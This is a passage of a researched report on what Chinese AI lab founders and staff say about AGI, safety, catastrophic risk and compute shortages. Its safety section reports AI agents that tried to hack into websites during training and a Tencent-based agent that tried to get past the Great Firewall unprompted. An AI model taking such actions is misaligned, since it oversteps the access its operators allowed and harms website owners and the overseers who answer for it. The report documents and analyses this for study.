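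Liang expected three or four Chinese model makers to survive, with only modest differences in cost and speed, and did not describe AI as a race that one company or country would win. He thought China's role in the world would probably be to produce the most AI at the lowest price. He said a company that tried to keep the gains to itself would be left behind by history. He called this attitude "restraint" and said openly that he favored it because giving up some profit now made DeepSeek more likely to reach AGI.

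Publishing the weights costs DeepSeek less than it might seem. Liang told investors that DeepSeek sets its prices so that revenue pays for the hardware in ten months. Other companies can run the same models, but their costs are higher, so they could undercut DeepSeek only if it charged much more.

### The AGI-Next summit

On 10 January 2026, Tsinghua University and Z.ai, which had just listed its shares in Hong Kong, brought together several of DeepSeek's rivals in Beijing; DeepSeek did not attend. ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026) translates about half of a 40-page transcript of the talks and the panel. Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models* (2026) covers only the panel but includes passages that ChinaTalk cut.

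Tang Jie, a Tsinghua professor and Z.ai's chief scientist, told the audience not to conclude from the success of Chinese open models that China had overtaken America. He pointed out that a ranking of open models leaves out most American models. ChinaTalk translates him as saying that the gap "might still be widening", and Geopolitechs as saying that it may not have narrowed. The first claim is considerably stronger, but both are surprising from a founder, who would be expected to reassure his company's new shareholders.

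Tang was less concerned with chips than Liang. He agreed that larger models and more data still brought gains, but called scaling the dumbest way to make progress, because a lab might spend one or two billion and get little back. He wanted to measure "intelligence efficiency", the gain in ability per unit of investment, and was confident that a new approach would emerge during 2026. He thought machines might one day be self-aware, even conscious, and said this was worth exploring.

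The moderator, Li Guangmi, asked the panel how likely it was that the world's leading AI company would be Chinese in three to five years. Lin Junyang called it a dangerous question, since speakers at such an event are not supposed to pour cold water on everything. When Li pressed him for a number, he said 20%, a figure that appears in both transcripts, and added that this was already very optimistic. Yao Shunyu called the probability "quite high". Neither he nor Tang gave a number.

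Nobody defined "leading", and Lin did not seem to care much about it. He said he could accept not being the best in the world as long as Qwen's models solved real problems. He made his 20% forecast about competition because the moderator asked for one, and it doesn't show that he thinks of his own work as a race.

Lin explained his low odds by saying that American compute might be 10 to 100 times greater than "ours," which could mean China's or Alibaba's. The spending figures Kyle Chan gave Congress imply a smaller gap between individual companies, with Microsoft spending about 4.5 times as much as Alibaba each year. Lin may have been comparing countries, or accounting for the limits on Alibaba's access to the best chips.

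He was more concerned about how the labs use their compute. OpenAI and others put a great deal of it into research on future models, he said, whereas Qwen used most of its own to serve customers. This difference can make the gap in research compute much larger than the gap in chips. If an American lab has ten times as many chips as a Chinese one and uses half of them for research, while the Chinese lab can spare only a tenth, the American lab has 50 times as much compute for research.

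Lin saw some advantage in scarcity, because a lab with few chips has to fit its algorithms closely to its hardware, which a rich lab has little reason to do. He also regretted a missed opportunity in 2021, when Alibaba's chip team asked him what kind of model it should design for, given that a new chip takes three years. He would not commit to an answer, but the model design he was using then remained in use.

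Yao Shunyu (not Andrew Yao, the Turing Award winner) worked at OpenAI before joining Tencent. He too listed hardware among the obstacles, above all lithography machines and the software that supports chips, but he put more weight on attitudes. In China, he said, "people still prefer to work on safer problems". By "safer" he meant more likely to succeed, not less dangerous. Once someone has shown that a method works, Chinese teams can usually reproduce it within months. They are much less willing to work on long-term memory or continual learning, where nobody knows whether any method will work.

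Lin's account suggests that this caution is partly an effect of the chip shortage, since a lab that can barely serve its customers has little compute left for risky research. But Liang told investors that DeepSeek's exploratory work on continual learning used very few chips and mainly needed ideas. If he is right, more chips alone would not make Chinese labs more adventurous. However, DeepSeek put off selling products for years, and Liang's point may not hold for a team like Qwen inside a large cloud business.

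Li Guangmi asked Lin whether he was afraid of the widening compute gap, but did not ask about catastrophic risk. Lin replied that people in this field could not let themselves be afraid. Yang Zhilin was not on the panel but gave a talk, mostly about how Moonshot trains its models. In it he quoted a conversation with Kimi, Moonshot's chatbot, about why people should continue to develop AGI. Kimi's answer was that giving up would limit what human civilisation could achieve, and that "we cannot allow fear to bring progress to a halt". The answer treats danger as a real objection but doesn't cover how great the danger is or what Moonshot would do about it.

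Lin came closer to describing a risk. Discussing what should follow current methods, he said that models would need to act on their own initiative instead of waiting for instructions. In Geopolitechs' transcript, he adds without prompting that this would raise a bigger problem than content safety. He worried more about models doing the wrong thing than saying it, and gave the example of throwing a bomb into a conference venue. He compared developing such models to raising a child, who needs good values as well as abilities. He still considered them a critical next step.

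Lin's distinction matters because *anquan* so often refers to control of content, and he clearly meant something else. A model that chooses to do harm is at least close to loss of control, but he did not mention extinction or say how likely such behaviour was. Zhang Bo, a senior scientist from Tsinghua who gave the closing address, was the speaker who talked most directly about AI surpassing people. He described a contradiction between wanting AI to take on ever harder tasks and fearing that it might become "a new kind of subject in its own right".

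### Yao Shunyu and Robin Li on AGI

Yao, by then Tencent's chief AI scientist, was more explicit about AGI five months later. At a company event in Beijing on 5 June, he said his personal goal was that "in China we should establish a long-term AGI organization". CNBC reports that he expected this to require foundational knowledge, products and exploratory research, and saw trillions of dollars of untapped potential. But he thought China's way forward was smaller models that perform basic tasks more consistently. CNBC contrasts his optimism with a warning from Anthropic the day before, but does not report that anyone asked him about the warning.

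Local authorities had helped to organise the event, and a senior Beijing official opened it. Yao was evidently comfortable announcing an AGI project in that setting, even though the government's AI+ Initiative doesn't mention AGI. Officials may not object to a company having its own long-term goal as long as it also builds useful products.

Robin Li, the chief executive of the search company Baidu, had earlier predicted that AGI would take until at least 2034. Liang's "two, five, or ten years", counted from July 2024, gives 2026, 2029 or 2034, so only his latest date fits Li's prediction. They may have been forecasting different things. CNBC does not report how Li defined AGI, while Liang in 2026 had in mind a model that can do everything people can and build its own successor. Lin said at AGI-Next that what people call AGI was really about solving unusual problems that a user could find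 no help with elsewhere, a standard that a model might meet much sooner.

### Shared complaints and separate interests

All of these leaders who discussed chips agreed that Chinese labs have too little compute. Liang said so to a journalist and to investors, and Lin and Yao said so to an industry audience. Geopolitechs' *A CCTV conversation* records that Wang Qian, a start-up founder, acknowledged on state television that China still lagged in computing power and semiconductors, though he thought it was level in talent. Leaders therefore seem to run little political risk by admitting the shortage.

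Complaining about the compute shortage also helps founders and chief scientists, because it gives investors and the state a reason to provide more money and gives a lab an excuse if its models are behind. Li Guangmi closed the AGI-Next panel with an appeal for more capital and compute. Tang, whose company sells to state customers, had just said that the government could help by giving researchers more time for real innovation. The shortage is real, but the claim that it explains the whole gap with Western labs deserves more suspicion, because it clears managers and researchers of all responsibility. Yao, who has experience of labs in both China and the US, did not make that claim.

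Their talk of AGI can also help them raise money and recruit, so it may reveal less about what they believe. Liang said in 2024 that the best people came to DeepSeek for the hard problems. But he committed to AGI when he had no plans to seek outside money, so this was unlikely to be a pitch to investors. He also depended on investors less than most founders do. Sinocism (2026) lists him as the largest contributor to the 2026 round, with 20 billion of the roughly 50 billion yuan, and he kept full voting control, according to ETO's *Chinese AI undercuts American models* (2026). According to 腾讯科技's *4小时、118个回答，梁文锋内部交流回应一切*, he wanted the money mainly to keep his team together, which fits his earlier remark that money was not what held DeepSeek back.

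Official goodwill is harder to do without. Lingua Sinica's *Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs* points out that labs need permits from the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, to operate their models in the country. The state also has a more direct connection with DeepSeek, since a national AI investment fund put 1 billion yuan into the 2026 round, about 2% of the total. By early 2025 Liang had taken part in a symposium on government policy with officials and the heads of state-owned companies, according to Fidelity's *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation*.

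These ties give a leader some reason not to suggest that his own product could escape control, since the regulator might believe him. But Chinese officials write about loss of control themselves, so the subject is not forbidden. Liang may be silent because he is cautious, because the subject doesn't interest him, or because nobody has asked. Lin raised the danger of badly behaved agents unprompted on a public stage, and in the next sentence said that the field should go ahead and build agents.

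## What lab staff tell visitors about AGI and catastrophic risk

Lab staff seldom speak at public events or to investors, as founders do, so most of what outsiders know about their views comes from people who have visited the labs and talked to them.

Most of these accounts come from one trip organised by SAIL Media. In late April and early May 2026, about ten writers and researchers from the United States and Britain spent nine days visiting AI companies in Beijing, Hangzhou, Shanghai and Shenzhen. Kevin Xu, a participant who writes the newsletter Interconnected, met people from eleven organisations, including all six frontier labs. He estimates that the group talked to researchers from about 85% of China's leading labs.

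### The trip as a source

The trip covered many labs, but Lingua Sinica, whose author was in the group, says the visitors generally met just a few people at each company. That would make a few dozen people in all, and the hosts presumably chose most of them. The visitors did not use a common questionnaire or select a sample of staff.

Many of the researchers they met were interns. According to Xu, most were doctoral students in their mid-twenties on internships of one or two years, and the labs gave them the same access to data and compute as full-time employees. They do core work on the models, but they cannot speak for the company because they may be back at university next year. Xu found that most had studied only in China. White (2026), in *Eight Days in China*, describes a more even mix, with many who had returned from American and British universities. White works for the Linux Foundation,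 which supports open-source software, and had known some of the labs for years, so he may have spent more time with their English speakers.

Some meetings took place in large conference rooms that made the visitors feel like foreign dignitaries, and others took place over meals or in hotel lobbies. Moonshot names its conference rooms after rock bands, and Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit* describes the group crowding into "Radiohead" to talk to several researchers at once. Lingua Sinica's account describes the company as strikingly informal. Even in an informal setting, someone who answers questions in front of colleagues and a group of foreign writers is not speaking in private.

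Readers usually cannot tell who said what. Xu combined remarks from different labs into composite observations and left out the labs' names because so many of the conversations were informal. A remark in his account could come from DeepSeek or from the payments company Ant Group, and readers cannot tell how many people agreed with it. Lingua Sinica is more specific about Moonshot, but not about individuals.

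The hosts also had reasons to be careful about what they said. Lingua Sinica warns that they were trying hard to make a good impression. *The Beijing News*, a Chinese newspaper that covered the trip, quoted an anonymous source who had met the group and called the exchange a good opportunity to spread the influence of Chinese models overseas. The timing was also awkward for talking to Americans, because as the meetings began, Chinese authorities ordered the American company Meta to undo its purchase of Manus, a start-up with Chinese founders. White reports that they also barred some Manus executives from leaving the country. He noticed no effect on his conversations with engineers, though he could hardly have known what they were leaving out.

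At least ten articles came out of the trip, but they aren't independent accounts, because the writers sat in many of the same meetings and helped each other write. Lingua Sinica thanks one companion for comments on the draft and Xu for remembering "a crucial conversation" better than its writer did. If four visitors repeated one researcher's joke in their newsletters, a reader could easily mistake it for a widespread opinion.

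### AGI as one's own replacement

When the visitors asked researchers to define AGI, several answered in almost the same words: "AGI is when the AI can replace me!" Xu heard this from more than a few people at different labs. In *Mandate of AI* (2026), Afra Wang, the only member of the group who grew up in China, also reports hearing the same modest sentence "in different mouths". A technician at Moonshot told Lingua Sinica that AGI would arrive when AI could do his job as well as he could.

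Xu detected little worry in these answers. The researchers were curious whether a machine could become more capable than its maker, and if it did, they would happily find something else to do. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models at the Allen Institute for AI in the US, wrote about the trip in Interconnects' *Notes from inside China's AI labs*. He met a researcher who had thought of becoming a professor but now wondered why any student would want to talk to him. Others didn't take the question very seriously. Someone at Moonshot said AGI was the "friends you make along the way", and a screen in Z.ai's showroom permanently shows the company's progress towards AGI as 42%, a reference to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*.

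Wang contrasts Chinese ideas of AGI with Silicon Valley's interest in recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems repeatedly build better ones. But the people who gave this definition were AI researchers, and an AI that could fully replace them could build its own successor, as Liang Wenfeng expects. They may have meant that, or only that a coding assistant would soon write all their code. Neither Xu nor Wang reports anyone asking which they meant. The definition sounds modest, but it is weak evidence that Chinese researchers have modest expectations of AI.

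Visitors outside the trip heard similar definitions. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) describes conversations around the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July. Alvin Graylin, a technology fellow at the Asia Society who wrote the part about labs, reports that the labs defined AGI as "smart enough to do human work" and saw it as one long-term goal among several. Brian Tse, who runs the Beijing safety organisation Concordia AI, had already said in October 2025, on The Cognitive Revolution's podcast *Chinese AI*, that Chinese developers cared less about AGI timelines than about practical applications. Neither man based his view on the SAIL trip, so together they support it better than another account of the same dinners would.

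White's account fits this definition less well. He writes that the people he met over eight days talked about AI as a way for one person to do more, or to leave a large company and start a small one. None of them described their work on agents as building tools to replace their colleagues. This doesn't contradict the definition, since a researcher can expect AI to take his job one day and still regard today's agents as help. But it suggests that those who joked about being replaced were thinking of themselves at some later date, rather than of the people who would soon use their products.

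### Safety research and catastrophic risk

Technicians at Moonshot, which Lingua Sinica considered one of the most research-oriented companies on the route, made the bluntest remarks about risk. They called AI safety research "overrated" and saw little need to study the dangers of superintelligence in their own models, because the company had so little compute. One of them said he worried more about AI's effect on the job market than about existential risk. That is one person's view, but most researchers in the international surveys also ranked extinction behind more immediate harms.

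The argument about compute is ambiguous. Moonshot may have too few chips to spare any for safety research, in which case more chips could lead to more research. Or its staff may believe that a company with so few chips won't build a superintelligent model and so has none to study. Lingua Sinica's wording suggests the second reading. If so, their lack of concern depends on Moonshot staying behind, and it should fade as the company gets more compute or learns to do more with what it has.

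Several developers went further with Graylin in July, arguing that if Washington really cared about safety, it would let Chinese labs have more chips, because labs with few resources are more likely to cut corners on testing. Labs that want chips have an obvious interest in saying so. Lingua Sinica reported that staff postponed safety problems at every lab on the trip, including those with plenty of compute. Xu heard that some labs devoted about half of their compute to research, so they could presumably have spent a little of it on safety. A shortage of compute probably makes safety work harder, but it doesn't explain why staff at a well-supplied lab would have the same attitude.

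Some staff were nevertheless working on a problem close to loss of control. A developer who trained agents told the visitors that the main difficulty was stopping the agents from hacking into websites. The developer's team had written its own safety framework and borrowed from METR, an American organisation that tests what AI agents can do on their own. Lingua Sinica described similar behaviour in its test of Tencent's version of OpenClaw, an agent program that became a craze in China in early 2026. While looking for information, the agent tried to get past the Great Firewall, which blocks foreign websites.

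An agent that breaks into a website nobody told it to touch is out of its makers' control, if only briefly and on a small scale. The developer seems to have treated this as a product engineering problem, and might well have answered "no" if asked about existential risk. A visitor who asks only about extinction or superintelligence will therefore miss some of the most relevant work in these labs. Technicians had been working on the problem for months before China's internet regulator published its guidance on agents, so at least some of them did more than the rules required.

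The visitors heard less about catastrophic misuse, such as help with weapons. Lingua Sinica infers from private conversations that people thought it would be a problem if criminals or terrorists got hold of a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos. Nobody made clear whether a Chinese lab would publish the weights of such a model. In a conference room, a Chinese policy expert told the group that safety researchers worried about ordinary individuals being able to advance frontier models. When asked directly whether open-source AI was a concern, the expert paused briefly, said no, and then praised it for helping poorer countries to develop. The expert did not work at a lab, but the exchange shows that a single answer in a formal meeting may be unreliable.

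White sums up the labs' attitude as "Safety is present, not dominant". He found that most major labs employed safety researchers who did genuine work, but on content moderation, legal compliance and misuse. All of these can count as *anquan*, so a visitor who asked about one could easily get an answer about another. Xu reports that everyone wanted AI not to "do bad things", a phrase broad enough to cover both a chatbot's remarks about Taiwan and an AI-caused pandemic.

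Xu, Wang and Lambert mention no lab employee who was seriously afraid of human extinction. This is weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose, for illustration, that the group asked 30 randomly chosen staff about it, that one in ten staff had such a fear, and that half of those would admit it to a foreign visitor. Each conversation would then have a 5% chance of bringing the fear to light. The chance of hearing nothing in all 30 would be

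0.95³⁰ ≈ 0.21,

or about one in five. If half of all staff were afraid and half of those would say so, the chance of hearing nothing would be only about one in 5,600. The trip is therefore good evidence that fear of extinction is not both common and openly expressed in these labs. It can't show that fewer than a tenth of the staff feel it, or that many don't feel it and keep quiet.

### Why they had so little to say about society

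The visitors agreed that Chinese researchers said much less than their American counterparts about what AI would do to society, but disagreed about why. Lambert describes the students who build the models as modest, willing to do unglamorous work and free of the "philosophical chatter" that can distract scientists. He says far fewer of them than of their American counterparts had sophisticated opinions about AI's long-term social risks or wanted to influence the outcome. They seemed puzzled when he raised such questions, which he calls "a category error to them". One researcher cited the writer Dan Wang's idea that engineers run China and lawyers run America.

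Lambert first explained the researchers' unwillingness to speak as "extreme humility" and wrote that they did not want to comment on subjects they were not informed about. In a correction published on 7 May, he instead attributed it to their upbringing and education in a system that does not encourage debate about how society should be organised or changed. He still thinks humility can play a part.

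Wang agrees with Lambert's observation but calls the appeal to a Chinese engineering temperament "culturally essentialist", meaning that it treats a response to circumstances as a national trait. In her view, Silicon Valley's technology industry expects to define the future, while in China that right belongs to the state. She thinks Chinese companies therefore build the technology and leave questions about jobs, inequality and the meaning of human life to the government and the academic institutions it funds.

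Wang also suggests that the researchers were being careful. She calls their answers about replacing themselves "the wisdom of what not to say", because researchers can safely predict their own redundancy in front of foreigners who may write it down. This differs from the claim about the state's role because it implies that the researchers have opinions to hide, while those who have accepted that society's future is not their business may have none. Her description of the labs allows for both, since some talked openly and others stayed guarded.

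Xu sees a division of labour between researchers and the government. Researchers told his companions that AI should be safe, and that the government could and should ensure this. He finds this "quintessentially Confucian in some ways", but his main argument is practical. American researchers who worry about AI can campaign, go on podcasts or lobby politicians. Xu argues that ordinary researchers in China have no comparable way to influence policy, so there is little point in spending time on it.

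Fear of saying the wrong thing is probably not the whole explanation, because lab staff were frank about other delicate matters. They told the visitors that they used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which is blocked in China. According to Lingua Sinica, researchers also put little faith in the government's target of 70% AI penetration in key areas of Chinese life and infrastructure by 2027. The Moonshot staff departed from the official line when they called safety research overrated, since Chinese officials regularly say that AI must be safe. Lab staff may still have kept quiet about subjects they thought more dangerous.

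Lambert adds that the researchers also shrugged off questions about business, saying it wasn't their problem. Commercial strategy is hardly a political taboo, so they may have had a narrow idea of their job. That fits Xu's and Lambert's explanations better than the idea that they were hiding political opinions, though company secrecy could also have led them to brush off the questions.

Xu's explanation, the lack of democratic channels, is also incomplete. It can explain why a Moonshot engineer doesn't lobby for a law, but not why the engineer thinks safety research is overrated, because engineers can test whether Kimi deceives its users without any political influence. The developer whose agents hacked websites had no such channels either and still built a safety framework. The Moonshot engineer's view of safety research seems more likely to come from pressure to release products and a belief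 that the lab's own models are not yet dangerous.

None of the visitors separates the effects of nationality from those of age and rank. They compared Chinese students in their twenties with the American researchers they knew, many of whom speak in public and hold senior jobs. Lambert points out that OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer internships, so those labs have no obvious counterparts to the people he met in China. A 25-year-old intern at an American company might also prefer to discuss training methods over lunch with foreign journalists.

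Lambert wrote on Interconnects that he had found the labs respectful of each other, but a reader who claimed to work at one of them replied under the article that tribalism between the labs was real and that "people did not want to show it to a visitor". The reader also doubted that a strong engineering culture would be enough to build superintelligence, arguing that this also takes people mature enough to be responsible for it and an understanding of society, politics and morality. The reader wrote that "a pure engineering mindset and also … power" often overwhelm these broader perspectives in practice.

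Nobody has verified that the reader works at a lab, and someone who writes long English comments on an American newsletter may not be typical. But if the claim is true, at least one employee does not consider these questions a category error, and says that colleagues hide things from visitors. The reply is also consistent with the narrow engineering focus that Lambert saw, and its use of the word "power" suggests that hierarchy or politics maintains that focus, as Wang and Xu would expect. Another reader defended the explanation that Lambert had withdrawn, writing that Chinese people tend not to speak boldly about subjects outside their expertise and calling this "a humble virtue".

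Xu's division of roles fits the most observations if it is limited to public questions. It accounts for the trust in government, the lack of interest in policy and the absence of visible distress. It also allows for researchers who worry privately but see no use in saying so. Visitors cannot easily tell these researchers from those who have never thought about the matter.

### What later visitors found

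Graylin went to China about three months after the SAIL group and talked to officials, executives, developers and other practitioners. He concluded that frontier labs generally treated safety as "a compliance obligation" rather than a research priority. Developers already found the rules burdensome. Loss of control was largely absent from the labs' priorities, although some Chinese safety institutions were paying it more attention. Regulators were mainly concerned with controlling information, so a lab could comply fully and still do little about dangerous capabilities.

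This agrees with what White and Lingua Sinica found in the spring, and it comes from different meetings. The developer with the hacking agents doesn't quite fit, since that team started before there was any guidance on agents. But an agent that attacks websites is also a bad product, so perhaps labs wait for instructions unless a danger affects their customers.

Nathan Labenz, who hosts The Cognitive Revolution, spent two weeks in China in July. In *Nathan Goes to China* (2026), he argues that China cares about AI safety and that Americans who say otherwise are mistaken. He paid for the trip himself, apart from about half a dozen meals, and does not name the people or companies he met.

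His strongest story from inside a company concerns senior managers at a large technology firm, including the heads of marketing and communications, the general counsel and the head of AI security. He says they "almost pounded the table" as they insisted that they cared about catastrophic risks, including chemical, biological and nuclear ones. They also told him that their AI agent read American discussions of AI safety and sent them a report every day. Part of their job is to reassure visitors, so what they said is weak evidence of what the engineers think. The daily report is better evidence that the company is interested in the subject, because otherwise it would have no use for one.

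Labenz had the impression that start-ups cared less than large companies. He suggests that established firms have more to lose if they upset the government, and more money for testing. He also suspects that start-ups feel safe following American labs, because if models of a given ability have been on the market for a year without a disaster, one more will probably make little difference. The Moonshot staff made a similar argument about superintelligence, which also relied on being behind.

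Several people also told Labenz that the newest open-weight models are too large to run on a laptop, so most will reach the public through businesses that governments can regulate. He thinks this is partly right, but that Chinese researchers and officials underestimate the danger abroad. Chinese authorities could probably find and close an unregistered service at home, but few other governments could. A group with enough money to rent a server could also run the models itself.

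The labs' published work is more mixed than their managers' assurances suggest. Labenz cites a Concordia AI review which found that five of ten major Chinese companies had recently published a safety evaluation along with a model, though not with every release. He also says that Chinese models have weaker safeguards than American ones on average, mainly because OpenAI and Anthropic are so far ahead of everyone else. Anthropic sponsored the episode, but Concordia's comparison of 47 models and tests by the American organisation FAR.AI support his comparison.

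Labenz says most Chinese safety research comes from universities. In Concordia's database, it grew from a couple of papers a month in 2023 to 50 to 60 a month by mid-2026. The labs recruit their interns from universities, so an engineering education probably doesn't leave young Chinese researchers unable to understand safety questions. More likely, the same person can study deception in models as a doctoral student and be expected to improve a model's scores as an intern.

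Even the academics did not sound like safety researchers in California. Labenz asked a widely published professor in the field whether colleagues compared their estimates of "p(doom)", the probability that AI leads to catastrophe, over lunch. The professor said no and asked whether Americans really did that. The academics also did not read *AI 2027*, a well-known American scenario about rapid AI progress, because it was too political. When Labenz asked another time whether Chinese philosophy could guide the values of AI systems, a professor replied that they were all engineers who had never really studied philosophy. So people who work on AI safety full time also tend to avoid large speculative questions, and avoiding them does not necessarily mean that someone thinks the risks are unreal.

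Labenz also heard that some people in China see AI safety as a Western ploy to slow the country down, although nobody he met said so. That suspicion could be another reason an engineer might call the field overrated, particularly when an American is asking. The Moonshot staff gave compute as their reason, and there is no sign that this suspicion influenced them.

### A year at ByteDance Seed

The most detailed account by a named researcher comes from Zhang Chi, who worked on ByteDance's Seed team from early 2025 until about March 2026. Che interviewed him in April for the podcast *Into Asia* (*A Year Inside ByteDance's AI Lab*), after he had left to become an assistant professor at Peking University and no longer had to represent the company. The interview was separate from the SAIL trip.

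Zhang was on a team that taught models to write mathematical proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each proof. The team wanted to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, partly so that ByteDance could boast about it, and reached silver-medal level in the summer of 2025. Managers then gave the team more responsibility for the performance of ByteDance's released models, and Zhang began to find the work boring.

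He said the atmosphere was relaxed and nobody forced anyone to do anything, but leaders judged their teams by scores on particular benchmarks, and a researcher whose model fell too far behind could expect a worse evaluation. His team had felt no government pressure to take AI in a particular direction, he said, and the company's main goal was to catch up. This suggests a simpler reason for researchers' silence about society than any the visitors gave. Spending a month studying whether the model could mislead its users would presumably have done little to help a team member's next evaluation.

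Zhang did not believe that more data and larger models would be enough to produce AGI, although he expected them to be very useful. His view may not be typical of Seed. He did his doctorate under Zhu Songchun, who holds the same view, and later worked at Zhu's institute. When Che asked how widely ByteDance's leaders believed that scaling would lead to AGI, Zhang gave only his own opinion.

Che did not ask about safety or catastrophic risk, and Zhang did not raise either. Zhang named several of Seed's teams, including one for evaluation but none for safety. He said he could not list them all, so Seed may still have had a safety team.

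He did talk about being replaced, though less cheerfully than the interns who joked about it with the SAIL group. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex had become so useful that part of him no longer wanted to take on doctoral students, since he could give the work to the software and save a lot of money. But he wondered who would do the research when he was old if he trained no students.

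## What lab staff say about chips and American rivals

The researchers who met the SAIL group had far more to say about chips than about society. After questioning one lab for almost two hours, the visitors told their hosts in return roughly how many GPUs, the processors that do most AI computing, OpenAI has for each researcher. Kevin Xu reports in Interconnected that the hosts' jaws dropped, though he doesn't give the number. He adds that American researchers complain about compute too, so complaints alone are weak evidence of how bad the shortage is. The hosts' surprise is better evidence, because they can hardly have prepared it.

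### From the chip shortage to the researcher's desk

Researchers usually test an idea for improving a model at small scale first. The fewer chips a lab has, the fewer ideas its staff can test and the longer they wait for results. Interns may still be better off at a lab than at a university. Xu heard that professors send their doctoral students to the labs because no university has enough compute to test the students' ideas.

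Some labs told Xu that they use 60% of their compute for research, 20% for pre-training and 20% for post-training. In pre-training, a model learns from an enormous quantity of text. Its developers then teach it to follow instructions, reason and use tools in post-training.

That adds up to 100% and leaves nothing for customers, yet Lin Junyang said at AGI-Next that Qwen used most of its compute to serve them. Either the labs that gave Xu these figures have few customers, or they left serving out of the calculation. If they left it out, the share for research could be much smaller than it looks:

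| Use of chips | Split as Xu reports it | Same split if half of all chips serve customers |
|---|---|---|
| Research | 60% | 30% |
| Pre-training | 20% | 10% |
| Post-training | 20% | 10% |
| Serving customers | 0% | 50% |

Xu thinks it makes sense for a lab with few chips to use 60% of them for research, because a failed large run would set the lab back badly and small experiments make failure less likely. That may well be the reason, but he doesn't say how American labs divide their chips, so 60% could be normal for any lab.

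Most Chinese labs lack the resources for many large training runs, according to Xu, and the runs they do attempt can be very slow. Nathan Lambert was shocked when one lab told the group how long its pre-training had taken. He told the podcaster Grace Shao, in *Nathan Lambert Reflects on China's AI Labs*, that most American companies now try to keep a large run to a few months at most, and that he wasn't sure this lab would have survived a failure. He took the length of the run as a sign that the lab's largest cluster was small. A run that takes two months on 20,000 chips would take eight months on 5,000 if each chip did the same amount of work. During that time the researchers can change little about the model's basic design, while their competitors release new models.

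The need to serve customers also limits which models researchers build. Lambert told Shao that a Chinese lab could train a model with 2.5 trillion parameters but could barely run it for users. The lab would need many of Nvidia's newest racks, which each link dozens of chips. A model that few people can use earns little, and labs need that income to pay for research. Lambert therefore expects the gap with the leading American labs to widen.

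Moving a model between Nvidia's and Huawei's chips takes time because the two need different software, so engineers have to rewrite and retune their code. Graylin and colleagues see this work as a further burden on top of China's shortage of computing power. Afra Wang writes in *Mandate of AI* that she had read that DeepSeek released its V4 model late because it was moving its training software from Nvidia to Huawei.

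### Nvidia for training, Huawei for serving

Lab staff all want Nvidia chips for training. Lambert described the mood as "desperation" in Interconnects and thought it obvious that the labs would buy more Nvidia chips if they could get them. Staff also spoke well of Huawei's chips, but for inference, which means running a finished model for users. Inference is easier to move to new hardware than training, because a training run has to keep thousands of chips working in step for weeks.

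The practitioners whom Alvin Graylin met in July thought less of Huawei's chips, putting them about two generations behind the leading international ones. One described them as "less than H100", referring to a chip that Nvidia announced in 2022. Graylin adds that Huawei's strategy of linking thousands of weaker chips improves training speed more than it reduces the cost of each answer. Huawei's chips may therefore work well enough for inference but still be expensive to use for it.

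One founder told Wang that buying Huawei chips was required but that his company didn't use them. Lambert's conversations suggest this may be because the company has few users. He told Shao that such labs buy the chips because someone tells them to and then have no work for them, while labs with many users have worked out how to run their models on Huawei hardware. Neither Lambert nor Wang reports who gives the instruction. They were on the same trip, so they could be describing the same company. But if many labs leave their Huawei chips idle, sales figures exaggerate how much of China's AI runs on domestic hardware.

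Sources also disagree about whether anyone has trained a frontier model on Chinese chips. Eye on China's *Where Are They Now* presents DeepSeek's V4 as a documented transition from American hardware to a fully domestic stack. Lambert told Shao that he didn't believe DeepSeek had trained it on Huawei chips, and that people had trained only tiny models on them. He may be too dismissive, since Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) reported that developers had begun to train some models on domestic chips, and Z.ai has reportedly trained a version of GLM on Huawei hardware. How much the GLM example proves depends on the model's size and on whether Z.ai used Huawei chips for pre-training or only for a later stage. Liang Wenfeng's comments to investors fit Lambert's view better, because he used Nvidia chips as the unit when he estimated what a much larger model would take.

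The labs' actions mostly match what their staff say. Xu found that most still relied on Nvidia chips they had bought before Washington tightened the rules. Others rented capacity from large cloud companies, which was legal at the time. By July, according to Graylin, frontier training depended largely on Nvidia Blackwell-class hardware that labs accessed through partners abroad. Labs would have less reason to do this if they thought Huawei's chips were good enough for training. Some may also use smuggled chips, but Xu's group didn't ask because it didn't want to embarrass its hosts.

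Not every lab has these options. Lambert thinks ByteDance and Alibaba can keep up for longer because they have used Nvidia chips in foreign data centres for years. Shao expects Z.ai to have more difficulty because it is on the Entity List, the US government's list of foreign organisations that need special permission to receive American technology. Researchers at ByteDance and Z.ai could therefore have quite different problems in mind when they complain about the controls.

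### A binding limit

The simplest reading of all this is that the controls hold Chinese labs back. Kai Williams, who was on the trip, made that the headline of his article in Understanding AI and called it a big lesson of his visit. He cites an estimate that OpenAI alone has about as much compute as the entire Chinese AI industry. Such estimates involve guesses about chips that companies don't disclose, but the difference would be enormous even if this one were wrong by a factor of two. Anthropic calls the controls "incredibly successful" in an essay on AI leadership in 2028, but it competes with the Chinese labs and would benefit if they stayed short of chips.

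Chinese models are surprisingly good if the limit is so severe. Lambert compares them with American models from three to nine months earlier, and Eye on China cites a Stanford estimate that the performance gap between the two countries' best models shrank from over 30 percentage points in May 2023 to 2.7 by March 2026.

RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) offers a way to reconcile the two. It predicted that Chinese models would match American ones that year but that the United States would keep a large lead in total compute. If Chan's later estimate of a lag of several months is right, the first prediction was too optimistic about the Chinese labs, but the distinction between model quality and total compute is still useful. A lab needs a certain amount of compute to build one good model, and much more to run it for hundreds of millions of people while trying out ideas for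 the next. Benchmark scores mostly reflect the compute needed to build the model, so a severe shortage may hardly affect them.

The controls' share of the remaining lag is harder to work out. Chan lists a shortage of capital alongside the shortage of chips, and in 2026 Beijing kept many H200s out. Data is another cause. A researcher at a Beijing lab told Shao in February that American labs buy specialised datasets under exclusive contracts, sometimes for tens of millions of dollars. Chinese labs wait two or three months for the exclusivity to end and then pay a tenth or a twentieth of the price. That wait could keep a lab months behind however many chips it had. The controls probably do constrain Chinese labs, but they may not be the main reason for the lag.

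### A spur to efficiency and self-reliance

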